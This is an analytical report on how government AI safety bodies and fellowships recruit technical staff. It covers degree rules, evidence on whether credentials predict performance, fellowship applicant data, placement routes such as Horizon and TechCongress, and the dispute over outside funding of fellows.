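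To separate the effect of political connections from other differences, researchers looked at mayoral elections won by less than five percentage points. Supporters of the narrow winner and the narrow loser should be much alike, apart from which side won. In the years after the election, 22.5% of the losing side's supporters had public jobs. Supporting the winner raised the chance of having one by 10.5 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly half. Most of the increase was in jobs that did not require a competitive exam.

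Less qualified supporters gained more from backing the winner. In jobs that required a university degree, it raised the chances of being hired by 6.9 points for supporters without a degree and 5.4 points for those with one. Council candidates who had earned the most in the private sector also gained less than those who had earned the least.

Many of the recruits lost their jobs as soon as their party lost power. If mayors had simply been good at spotting talent among people they knew, recruits who had shown their ability should have kept their jobs. Colonnelli and colleagues conclude that the jobs were mainly a reward for political support.

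This is good evidence that discretion can lead to worse appointments, but a Brazilian mayor rewarding a donor has different motives from a research manager at UK AISI, who has to work with the person hired and will suffer from a weak friend's mistakes. The study also measured qualifications and past earnings, not how well people did their public jobs. It supports checks on discretion, such as independent panels and published reasons, more strongly than it supports written exams for researchers.

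### What happens when employers drop the degree

Employers that remove a degree requirement often keep hiring graduates. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, used a database of career histories to compare whom large American employers hired before and after they dropped the requirement from adverts for 11,300 roles.

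The share of recruits without a bachelor's degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Few roles had dropped the requirement at all, so the researchers estimate that the change helped about 97,000 people a year, fewer than one in 700 of those hired. The average conceals large differences between employers:

| Group | Share of employers | What happened after they dropped the requirement |
|---|---|---|
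| Leaders | 37% | They hired nearly 20% more people without degrees |
| In name only | 45% | Their hiring hardly changed |
| Backsliders | 18% | They hired more people without degrees at first, then stopped |

Sigelman and colleagues point out that managers compare candidates with each other, and that a degree is still an easy way to choose between them when an advert no longer asks for one. Government employers, including the State of Minnesota and the City of Denver, were well represented among the leaders, but Massachusetts was a backslider.

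At the leading employers, recruits without degrees were 10 percentage points more likely to stay over two years than their colleagues with degrees. This is encouraging, but it is not evidence that they did the work better. People may stay because they like the job or because they have fewer alternatives. These recruits' pay had also risen by an average of 25% when they took the jobs, which would give them a good reason not to leave.

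The newer research on American states mostly measures job adverts. By late 2024, 25 states had adopted policies to remove unnecessary degree requirements from state jobs. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the share of state job adverts requiring a degree fell by 2.5 percentage points for each year a policy was in force. Three of the four researchers work for Opportunity@Work, which promotes hiring people without degrees. The National Governors Association's *Empowering Progress* (2025) also reports that adverts without degree requirements grew faster in states with such policies.

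Figures on actual recruits are scarcer and harder to interpret. Pennsylvania removed the degree requirement from about 92% of its state jobs, and nearly 60% of new recruits have no degree, according to Lightcast's *Skills-Based Hiring*. Lightcast, which sells labour-market data, gives no earlier figure for comparison. Many state jobs never needed a degree, so the share could have been almost as high before the change.

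Certificates do not seem to solve the problem. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* summarises a 2026 study of more than 1,000 large employers by OneTen and the Burning Glass Institute. Where companies dropped degree requirements, the share of recruits with some other credential rose by only two percentage points. A fellowship such as MATS may count for more, because it is much more selective than most certificates and better known to the people hiring in AI safety. But the finding suggests that changing the job adverts at UK AISI or its American counterpart may not be enough. They would also need to publish, or at least track, how many people without degrees apply, reach an interview and get the job.

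### Does a doctorate predict good research?

None of these studies compares researchers with and without doctorates, and their measures of performance don't transfer easily to research. A supervisor can judge within a year whether a customs clerk is accurate, but the value of a research project may not be clear for much longer, and a few results may account for most of what a team achieves.

Simply comparing people with and without doctorates could overstate or understate the value of the degree. Doctorate holders will usually have published more, partly because the degree requires them to write papers and university jobs give them time to write others. If an employer's staff without doctorates do just as well as the rest, the degree could still be valuable, because the employer may have hired people without it only when their other work was exceptional.

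In a better study, the employer would give every applicant the same exercise before hiring anyone, and assessors would mark it without knowing who had a doctorate. The employer would later compare the job performance of recruits with similar marks. If those with doctorates did better, the degree would provide information that the exercise had missed. This would not show whether the doctorate had taught them anything, as Gleave believes, or had only sorted them, as in Spence's model, but an employer does not need to know that to choose between applicants.

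UK AISI is well placed to try this, since it already tests its technical applicants and its recent adverts do not mention degrees. But with only 100 recruits, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.2 either way, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a useful predictor from a useless one. The institute would have to pool its results with other employers' or collect them for several years.

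### Tests that a chatbot can take

The validity estimates come from research on tests that people took before chatbots could give them the answers, so the figure of 0.33 for work samples may be too high for a take-home coding exercise in 2026. Sackett's team compared long-established methods and did not cover newer ones, such as essays and video interviews scored by AI.

How far a test's validity falls depends on what its scores now measure. Suppose some applicants use AI heavily while others obey a ban on it. If this difference doubles the variance of the scores and is unrelated to job performance, a validity of 0.33 drops to about 0.23. The ban would also penalise honest applicants. Such bans are hard to enforce, including NIST's rule against using a chatbot for its unscored essays.

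UK AISI wants some of its researchers to direct AI agents and check their work, so a test that bans AI tools would leave out part of the job. The institute could instead let all applicants use the same model and mark how well they divide up the task, spot the model's errors and explain their decisions. Live questioning, such as UK AISI's discussion with applicants for programme manager, also helps. But it takes more staff time than marking a file of code, so employers with thousands of applicants will probably have to save it for the final stages.

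## Who has been hired, and who would be refused

No government AI testing body seems to publish the degrees its staff hold. Fellowships publish more about the people they train, but hardly anything about how many now work in government. These records suggest that requiring a doctorate would exclude most applicants to the best-known fellowship, while requiring a degree of any kind would exclude very few.

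### What employers publish about their staff

According to Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 staff in August 2025. About 90 were technical, and the rest, nearly two-thirds, worked in policy, operations and other jobs. On its website, AISI says its technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs" and its other staff from the prime minister's office, the national security community and companies. These former employers are a poor guide to what degrees staff hold, because people can work in academic labs with or without a doctorate.

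Pisonero Hernández reported that most staff in the EU AI Office's safety unit have "technical backgrounds", which could range from a doctorate in cryptography to ten years of running computer networks. Article 82 sets a minimum level of education for the unit's contract agents, but it is not known how many have a higher degree. In July 2026 the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

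Transformer also describes pressure on the AI Office to balance its staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, the staffing specialist, doubted that any written rule required this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. If so, a strong candidate from a well-represented country could be rejected despite meeting every published requirement.

NIST's careers page lists the kinds of experts who work at CAISI, but not how many there are. The Computing Research Association's survey covers new computing professors as a whole. Judging by the job adverts, nearly all professors in AI safety have doctorates, but there seems to be no count of the researchers and engineers employed on grants.

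Freedom-of-information requests have not shown which degrees the people hired hold. The 2024 reply from UK AISI's parent department gave the number of appointments by exception, and the Civil Service Commission's list of exceptions names the jobs. A request for degrees might fail, because an employer that doesn't require a degree may not record whether applicants have one.

### What fellowships publish about their alumni

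Three surveys and reports give the education of people who took part in MATS or ARENA:

| Group | Date | People counted | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, first four programmes | Early to mid-2024 | 72 (46% of alumni) | 20% had one |
| ARENA 7.0 participants | January–February 2026 | All 29 | 7 had one or were studying for one |
| ARENA 8.0 participants | May–June 2026 | All 26 | 12 had one or were studying for one |

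In the MATS survey, about 14 of the 72 respondents (roughly 20%) had doctorates, another 40% had a master's degree, and 40% had a bachelor's. About 85 alumni did not reply, so the share of all alumni with doctorates could be anywhere from 9%, if none of those 85 had one, to 63%, if all of them did. The true share is probably much nearer to 20% than to either extreme.

ARENA called its summer 2026 group its most academically senior so far. It accepted more people from universities and fewer software engineers than it had that winter. With only one group of 26, the shift could be due to chance, but many people on these courses already have the credentials a conventional employer would want.

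None of these reports gives the share of alumni now in government. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of current participants and alumni from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits, so only a minority work in government. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. For example, the study found 218 people from MATS, which gives a total of 446 fellows. People who have left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship.

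A later MATS survey, from 2025, covered government jobs, but the published results leave them out. It had 123 replies, mostly from recent participants, and people who were doing well were probably more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 21 a reference from their mentor. Some alumni evidently value the fellowship partly as a credential.

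Some people have gone from AI safety training programmes into government jobs. Joseph Bloom, who leads UK AISI's work on model transparency, took part in MATS. LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, lists UK AISI and the EU's AI Office among its alumni's employers. Alumni of GovAI, which trains people in AI policy, went to UK AISI and the US Senate in 2025. Programmes advertise their successes, so these examples don't show how often alumni apply for such jobs and fail to get them.

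### How many people each degree rule would exclude

Data on MATS applicants are a rough substitute for the missing data on government applicants. MATS applicants want to do AI safety research and have chosen a programme that does not require a degree. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives their education for five application rounds. The table uses the four rounds before summer 2026, which had 4,812 applications in total.

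| Minimum requirement | Example | Share of MATS applicants excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Any degree | AI Office technologists now, with a narrow exception for training | 2% |
| Master's degree | AI Office technologists in 2024 | 37–46% |
| Doctorate | Nearly all professorships | 71–78% |

The AI Office therefore widened its applicant pool far more by dropping the master's requirement than it would by dropping the bachelor's requirement. The arguments about people with no degree, such as Yudkowsky, apply to about one applicant in fifty.

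These figures probably understate the effect of degree rules. Some applicants MATS counts under "doctoral" may still be students, whom a strict rule would also exclude. Someone who dropped out of university may not appear under "no college". Talented people without degrees may not apply to MATS, perhaps because they assume it is for graduates. On the other hand, MATS rejects most applicants, and those it accepts might have more formal education than the rest.

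The doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% over the four rounds. It then apparently fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the percentages for that round add up to only 75%. If the missing 25% were all doctoral applicants, the share would be 33%. According to the written summary, applicants are becoming less formally educated, but the pool seems to have become more academic until early 2026. The table is too incomplete to show what happened next.

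### Why a staff list cannot show exclusion

Even a complete list of staff and their degrees would leave out everyone who applied and failed. Suppose two employers each have 50 researchers, 40 with doctorates and 10 without:

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with doctorates | 400 | 400 |
| Hired | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Applicants without doctorates | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 10 (10%) | 10 (1%) |

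The staff lists are identical, but an applicant without a doctorate was ten times as likely to get a job at Employer A. This does not prove that Employer B was unfair, since most of its 1,000 applicants may have lacked the skills. Employer A may not have been fair either, because if only exceptional people without doctorates applied there, they should have been hired at a higher rate than everyone else.

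People who never apply are even harder to count. An employer has no record of someone who sees "PhD" in an advert and closes the page, even if the next words are "or equivalent research experience".

The same problem affects attempts to check whether a test works. MATS (2026) found across three rounds of applications that a commercial coding test predicted who got a place but not how highly mentors later rated them. Its analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. But mentors rated only the people who got in, so range restriction could hide a real link. The analysis also found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other type of reference, so a selection process without a degree rule can still favour insiders.

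### The figures that would show it

An employer could test for exclusion by publishing how many applicants with each level of education passed each stage. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows what the totals look like for summer 2026:

| Stage | Applicants left | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen, by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
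| Reached review by individual mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Splitting such a table by education would help show where applicants without doctorates are turned away. If most were rejected when managers screened CVs, the managers might be using the degree as a proxy for skill. A lack of skill would be more likely if most failed a coding test marked by assessors who hadn't seen their CVs. For government jobs, the table would also need rows for vetting and for people who gave up while waiting.

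MATS does not publish this split, but its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports a similar one for gender. In summer 2026, 8.3% of 918 men and 7.0% of 430 women met the mentors' standard. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could easily be chance.

For people without degrees, the numbers would often be too small to be useful. One of the 25 non-binary applicants in that round met the standard, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 19.5%. The round before had about 26 applicants who had not been to college. UK AISI would probably have to combine several years of applications to learn much about such a small group. It should also count people instead of applications, because some try repeatedly. In summer 2026, 569 MATS applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

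Declined offers also affect who ends up on staff. If people with doctorates turn down an employer more often because companies pay them more, fewer of its staff will have doctorates, even if it prefers to hire people who do. Employers would need to record why candidates decline, since low salaries and long waits for clearance call for different remedies.

### Three applicants and the rules

The rules themselves are public, so it is possible to work out whom they would refuse. Consider three invented people:

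- **The self-taught researcher** has no degree and no long formal training, but has published two peer-reviewed papers and spent two years testing models at a non-profit.
- **The doctoral graduate** is a German citizen who took a doctorate in machine learning in California and moved to London a year ago.
- **The engineer** has a bachelor's degree in computer science, including the mathematics that US rules require, and ten years' experience of building software, but no publications.

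All three meet the EU's language requirements. The researcher and the engineer are assumed to be citizens wherever they apply, and to have always lived there, so that nationality doesn't decide every case. The American rows use the rules in the adverts the centre published before it stopped hiring.

| Post | Self-taught researcher | Doctoral graduate | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, technologist | Blocked: Article 82 does not accept papers or experience in place of a degree | Eligible: EU citizen with a degree | Eligible: a bachelor's degree is enough |
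| UK AISI, technical post without clearance | Eligible: no degree rule | Usually eligible: open to most nationalities, but some campaigns offer no visa | Eligible: no degree rule |
| UK AISI, technical post with Security Check | Eligible, subject to vetting | Uncertain: usually needs two years' UK residence | Eligible, subject to vetting |
| US centre, series 2210 | Uncertain: NIST must accept the experience as GS-12 level | Blocked: not a US citizen | Eligible: experience counts and no degree rule applies |
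| US centre, series 1550 | Blocked: no degree | Blocked: not a US citizen | Eligible: has the required degree and experience |
| University, professor | Blocked at nearly all universities: no doctorate | Eligible: has a doctorate | Blocked at nearly all universities: no doctorate |
| University, research assistant or engineer on a grant | Uncertain: each advert sets its own minimum | Eligible, though a postdoc would be more usual | Usually eligible: many posts need no doctorate |

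The engineer is eligible, or usually eligible, for six of the seven posts, more than the doctoral graduate, despite having far less education. But eligible applicants can still be rejected. Both UK AISI and the American centre wanted research scientists to have a research record, which the engineer, unlike the self-taught researcher, does not have.

Small changes to these histories would change who is eligible. A three-year degree in history would make the self-taught researcher eligible for the AI Office, but not for series 1550 or a professorship. If the doctoral graduate were American instead of German, they would normally be ineligible for the AI Office but eligible for series 1550 at the lower of its two usual levels, where doctoral study can replace experience. Their eligibility for series 2210 would remain uncertain, because NIST would have to accept the doctoral research as work experience.

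## Placement fellowships as another way in

Placement fellows do much the same work as the government staff around them but do not hold permanent government jobs, so an office can take them on without its normal recruitment process. Agencies also borrow people from universities and other employers, and some governments run short programmes for technologists. These routes avoid some of the rules that would keep out a self-taught researcher, but they mostly lead to policy work and seldom to the teams that test AI models.

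### Legal basis and pay

Congress is the easiest place to arrange a fellowship. Members and committees choose their own staff without grades or qualification standards, and House and Senate ethics rules let outside organisations pay for fellows on educational programmes. TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists on Capitol Hill, says in its *Application & Fellowship Resources* that fellows follow the same ethics rules as congressional staff and may have to disclose their finances.

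The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments, and certain kinds of non-profit lend employees to federal executive agencies. The two employers agree how to split the salary, and either may pay all of it. The employee must normally have worked for the lender for at least 90 days, so a researcher who lives on a personal grant and has no employer can't use this route.

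| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who pays | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional fellowship | House and Senate rules | Outside sponsor | About a year, sometimes renewable |
| Assignment to a US agency | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Home employer, agency or both | Two years, plus two more |
| US government technologist programme | Temporary federal appointment | Government | One or two years |
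| Secondment to a British department | Exception to the 2010 Act's competition rule | Home employer, often repaid by the department | Two years |
| Secondment of a national expert to the European Commission | Commission decision | Home employer, plus a Commission allowance | Four years |

None of these laws requires a degree, but the organisations that select the fellows often have rules of their own.

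### Horizon and the value of a doctorate

The best-known programme for AI policy is the Horizon Fellowship, which also covers biotechnology. It placed more than 80 people in government and think tanks between 2022 and January 2026 and planned to place another 35 that year, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon said its staff capacity was the main obstacle to further growth.

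Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for 2027:

| Level | Typical background | Base salary | Possible placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under three years' full-time work and no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | At least three years' relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
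| Senior fellow | At least 12 years' work, including leadership | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Horizon does not require a degree and accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise, but a doctorate still makes a large difference early in a career. Someone who has just finished one can enter as a fellow and work in a federal agency. A self-taught researcher who has spent two years testing models at a non-profit would normally enter as a junior fellow, earn $52,000 a year less and be placed in a think tank rather than a government office. These levels are only typical, so Horizon could make an exception.

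In summer 2026, Horizon also recruited for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in executive agencies as soon as possible. According to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), applicants needed US citizenship and usually at least two years' relevant experience. AI evaluation counted as relevant, as did expertise gained through self-study. Self-taught researchers with US citizenship therefore had a better chance here than in the main fellowship.

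Pay was $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows and started at $250,000 for senior fellows. CAISI's standards architect could earn at most $187,093. Outside money can therefore solve the pay problem Kupor described, but only while the fellowship lasts.

### TechCongress and AAAS

TechCongress began in 2015. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that he had struggled to find experts on technical questions while working for a House member. He modelled the programme on a fellowship that brings health professionals to Congress. It has placed about 140 people, including 15 in 2026, fewer than the 20 it had hoped to recruit that year (TechCongress, 2025).

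TechCongress does not require formal technical training, though it regards a technical degree at any level or a coding bootcamp as a good qualification. It expects early-career applicants to have two to six years of experience after an undergraduate degree, including years spent on a master's or doctorate but not internships. Someone who never went to university would have to ask how TechCongress would count their experience.

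The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much larger and older programme with much stricter entry requirements. According to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology*, applicants must be US citizens with either a doctorate or a master's in engineering and at least three years' experience after the degree. A spokesperson told 80,000 Hours that a computer science master's from an engineering school may also qualify. A programmer with only a bachelor's degree is ineligible even after ten years of building AI systems, although a doctorate in a social science such as sociology meets the degree requirement.

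AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class. Of these, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, where six formed a special group working on AI. Scientists, including those in industry, could apply directly to the AI group for the following year, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

### Programmes the government pays for

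The US General Services Administration runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows program. It chose 17 technologists for 2026 and sent them to ten agencies for a year, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026).

US Tech Force is meant to be far larger. OPM announced it in December 2025 with a target of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, serving terms of up to two years. It had no degree requirement, and agencies would pay roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Its main purpose is to modernise government technology, so recruits could easily spend their whole term on tax or benefits software without testing an AI model.

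In February 2025, President Trump ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows, a two-year programme for people with advanced degrees (Colgate University's *Presidential Management Fellows Program* sets out the old entry rules). Agencies could move fellows who completed it into permanent posts without another competition, which most of the programmes described here cannot offer. Its end closed a route from graduate school into a permanent federal career, but made little difference to people without degrees, who could never apply.

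### Who gets in

TechCongress's entry rules are fairly open on paper, and its recent fellows' backgrounds suggest that they are open in practice too. TechCongress's *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* contains 16 short biographies. Ten mention a degree, including three completed master's degrees. Two fellows were working towards doctorates, but none of the biographies mentions a completed one. Two fellows had studied political science and then worked in technology, one of them on teenagers' safety at Facebook.

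The other six biographies do not mention a degree, but those fellows may well have one, since people with ten years' experience often leave education out of a short biography. The list is therefore good evidence that TechCongress does not depend on doctorates, but weak evidence that it takes people without any degree. At AAAS, by contrast, nearly everyone has a doctorate because the rules require it.

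The selection process may help unconventional applicants. At TechCongress, reviewers first read the essays, policy memo and résumé without the applicant's name or photograph. Two interviews and reference checks follow. Horizon uses written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. These methods resemble the work samples that Sackett and colleagues rated well more closely than the résumé review in CAISI's adverts does.

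Both organisations also advertise that nearly all their fellows find a placement, and TechCongress says that none has ever failed to find one. Those rates cover only people who have already won a fellowship, so they don't measure how hard it is to win one. To judge that, an applicant would need to know how many people applied and, preferably, how applicants without degrees fared.

### The barriers that remain

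Citizenship is the most rigid barrier. TechCongress accepts only US citizens and people eligible for protection under DACA, the programme for immigrants who arrived as children without legal status. The German doctoral graduate from the earlier example could not join TechCongress, AAAS or Horizon's rapid response group.

Security vetting can also affect fellowship applicants. AAAS warns that its class size changes in the first few months of the year, partly because security clearances take different lengths of time. TechCongress fellows do not need a clearance, but some committees that handle secret material may be reluctant to take people without one. Among rapid response applicants, Horizon preferred those who already held a clearance, which favours people who have worked for the government before.

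TechCongress fellows must move to Washington. The program offers up to $2,000 for relocation and $2,000 for the first month's accommodation. The early-career stipend is $6,500 a month, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. This may be enough for a single person who was already planning to change jobs, but the fellowship is much less attractive to an engineer who would have to leave a well-paid job in San Francisco, or move a family, for a post that lasts about ten months.

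The programmes can be slow as well. Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowship closed in August 2026. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, train the fellows part-time from January to March, and match them with offices in April and May. Most would start work that summer, about a year after applying, which is hardly faster than an EPSO competition.

The programmes probably help most with personal connections. Aleena Khan, who manages TechCongress's recruitment, accepts that Congress is hard to enter without policy experience or contacts. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026), she describes the fellowship as "a master's in Congress". Fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works, then three weeks meeting offices that might take them. Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Outsiders therefore get a network after selection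 and do not need one beforehand, although a good reference from someone well known presumably still helps.

Horizon runs a remote, part-time Career Accelerator for people who are not ready for a full-time placement. It requires no minimum level of education or work experience, but participants generally need permission to work in the United States, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Participants can receive career grants of up to $100,000. Horizon had committed about $400,000 in grants to the first two groups, which had more than 60 members.

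### Policy work and technical work

A congressional fellow usually reads bills, briefs members, helps organise hearings and meets interest groups. Nine of the 15 placements in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) include AI, often alongside subjects such as energy, privacy or the future of work. TechCongress warns applicants that they will not build products. Fellows can influence AI safety law, but they get little practice in finding dangerous capabilities.

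In 2024, TechCongress recruited several experienced technologists to federal agencies for work closer to technical AI safety. *AI Security Fellowship* lists red-teaming, model assessments and advice on automated tests among the possible tasks, and the Department of Commerce among the possible hosts. Applicants needed seven or more years of experience or postgraduate study and had to pass a background check. The fellows were to help carry out President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, less than six months after they were due to start.

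The American testing centre also takes guest researchers, but they normally need an institution's backing, so this route is easier for a university scientist than for someone between grants.

### European counterparts

The European Commission's Blue Book traineeship takes nearly 2,000 people a year for five months of paid work. Trainees must have completed at least a three-year degree, so the scheme does not help people whom Article 82 would exclude. It gives trainees experience and contacts in Brussels, but they must still go through a contract-agent selection or an EPSO competition to stay.

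Secondment suits people who already work for a government. A Dutch ministry, for example, can lend a specialist to the AI Office and keep paying their salary, while the Commission adds an allowance. The specialist needs at least three years of relevant experience and must normally work for a public employer. They could test models in Brussels without becoming a contract agent, but a self-taught researcher would first have to get a job with a national government.

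The Talos Fellowship is the nearest European equivalent to Horizon. It trains people for careers in AI policy and can arrange placements of several months, mainly at think tanks. Alumni who then want to join the AI Office are subject to the same staff rules as everyone else. Britain also uses secondments, but these too require an employer willing to lend the person.

### After the fellowship

The programmes measure their results in different ways, so their figures are not comparable:

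| Programme | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs |
| TechCongress | About a third stay in government; 30 of the first 123 fellows became full-time congressional staff |
| AAAS | 40–50% were still working in policy the following year, according to an older estimate |

Horizon's figure is the highest partly because it counts policy jobs outside government, such as those at think tanks. TechCongress's count of congressional jobs is the most precise and gives a rate of 24%, or about 28% without the 14 fellows still serving in 2025. Another third of its alumni go to think tanks and civil-society groups, and the rest return to industry, usually in policy-related jobs.

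Even a high rate would not prove that a fellowship changed anyone's career, because people who apply already want to work in government. *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), from Harvard's People Lab, addresses this problem by comparing how employment changed over time for public-service fellows and for finalists who did not receive the fellowship. It found that the fellowship made people more likely to work in government later, and that this was not because fellows were more likely to have a job of any kind. The study did not cover AI safety fellowships in particular, but it supports the claim that a temporary place can lead to a lasting career.

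Several things stop the other fellows from staying. A congressional office can hire a fellow it likes if it has the money, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with a Horizon fellow in 2023, but an executive agency usually has to recruit the fellow under its ordinary rules. Someone without a degree might spend a fellowship year doing computer science at NIST. That year may count as the experience they need for a job in series 2210, but they would still be ineligible for series 1550, which requires a degree.

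There may also be no vacancy. The American testing centre was not hiring in autumn 2026, so even an excellent guest researcher could not have joined its staff. Temporary posts are easy to cut. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, has long borrowed professors to help run its programmes. Inside Higher Ed (2026), citing the journal Science, reported that the foundation abolished 75% of these posts in 2025.

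Some fellows leave by choice. A Horizon fellow on $130,000 might have to take a pay cut to join a congressional office, while AI companies may offer several times as much.

### The dispute over outside money

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed licensing companies that build advanced AI, and the fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense and State and at think tanks that advise the government.

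Critics had two main objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that fellows would draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Critics also saw conflicts of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Raji and others argued that licences would protect those companies from smaller competitors.

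Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon was independent of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said its grant to OpenAI was not an investment and that licences would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.

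Politico did find one document that casts some doubt on these replies. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview, and Horizon's later page about the fellowship did not include the wording about shared interests. This evidence suggests that the founders hoped to attract like-minded people, but it does not show that Horizon rejected anyone for their beliefs.

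Politico took many of the fellows' names and placements from Horizon's own website, so Fortune's (2023) description of the influence as covert seems too strong. The funding was harder to trace, and David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

The senators' offices disputed how much power the fellows had. Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow in his office worked under senior staff, and Todd Young's said the fellow in his had little to do with AI policy. But Open Philanthropy had told applicants that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members, so it evidently expected them to have some influence on policy.

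Other fellowships besides Horizon also receive outside funding. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* documents a series that Politico's reporter, Brendan Bordelon, later wrote about the money behind AI policy. A December 2023 article in the series found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund the AI fellows AAAS had placed in the Senate. Those companies had a more direct financial interest in AI law than a charitable foundation would.

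Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed that fellows in Congress should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. This would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also stop a donor who cares about AI from paying for any AI expert in Congress. Zwetsloot would prefer offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them, and hoped that such fellowships would eventually become unnecessary. Until Congress pays for those experts, an office that gives up its fellow may have to rely on lobbyists for technical advice.

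Existing safeguards only partly address the problem. TechCongress fellows must declare that they have no conflicting interests, including through a partner's finances, but the declaration does not cover the interests of TechCongress's donors. People assigned to agencies under the 1970 Act are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, which restricts work on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. If the employer is a non-profit such as Horizon, the restriction would not normally extend to the foundations that fund it. Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service*, an entry in a grants database, lists $12 million from four funders, so a rule that covered donors would have to account for the interests of each.

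Skaggs proposes disclosure, which would be cheaper and would keep the experts in place. Each office could publish its fellows' names, subjects and ultimate funders. Government-paid programmes such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows avoid private donors, but they give the sitting administration more control over who is recruited and what fellows work on.

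## Is AI safety becoming a profession?

AI safety research has full-time workers, selective training programmes and a young international association. It has no agreed syllabus, and nobody needs a licence to do it. Sociologists have proposed several tests of whether an occupation is becoming a profession, and AI safety does well on some and badly on others. AI assurance, a related business in which firms check AI systems for clients, is closer to becoming a profession, partly because the British government is trying to make it one.

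### Wilensky's five steps

Wilensky (1964) studied the histories of eighteen occupations in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* and concluded that most established professions took similar routes. People began doing the work full time, set up training schools, formed an association, campaigned for legal protection and adopted a formal code of ethics, usually in that order.

| Step | AI safety in late 2026 |
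|---|---|
| Full-time work | Taken: non-profits, companies, governments and universities all employ researchers |
| Training schools | Partly taken: fellowships such as MATS and ARENA, but no standard course or degree |
| Association | Begun: the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI |
| Legal protection | Not taken: no licence or protected job title |
| Code of ethics | Not taken, though a British group is writing one for AI assurance |

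The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) became a legal non-profit in November 2024. CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with IASEAI, says the association has more than 2,000 members. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second conference, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). But IASEAI is more like a broad coalition than a professional body, because it also campaigns for enforceable rules on AI companies and its council includes people from humanitarian and child-safety groups.

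Anyone interested in AI research can join the much older Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) for $135 a year, so membership is not evidence of competence. AAAI can expel members who break its code of conduct, but they can still work in AI.

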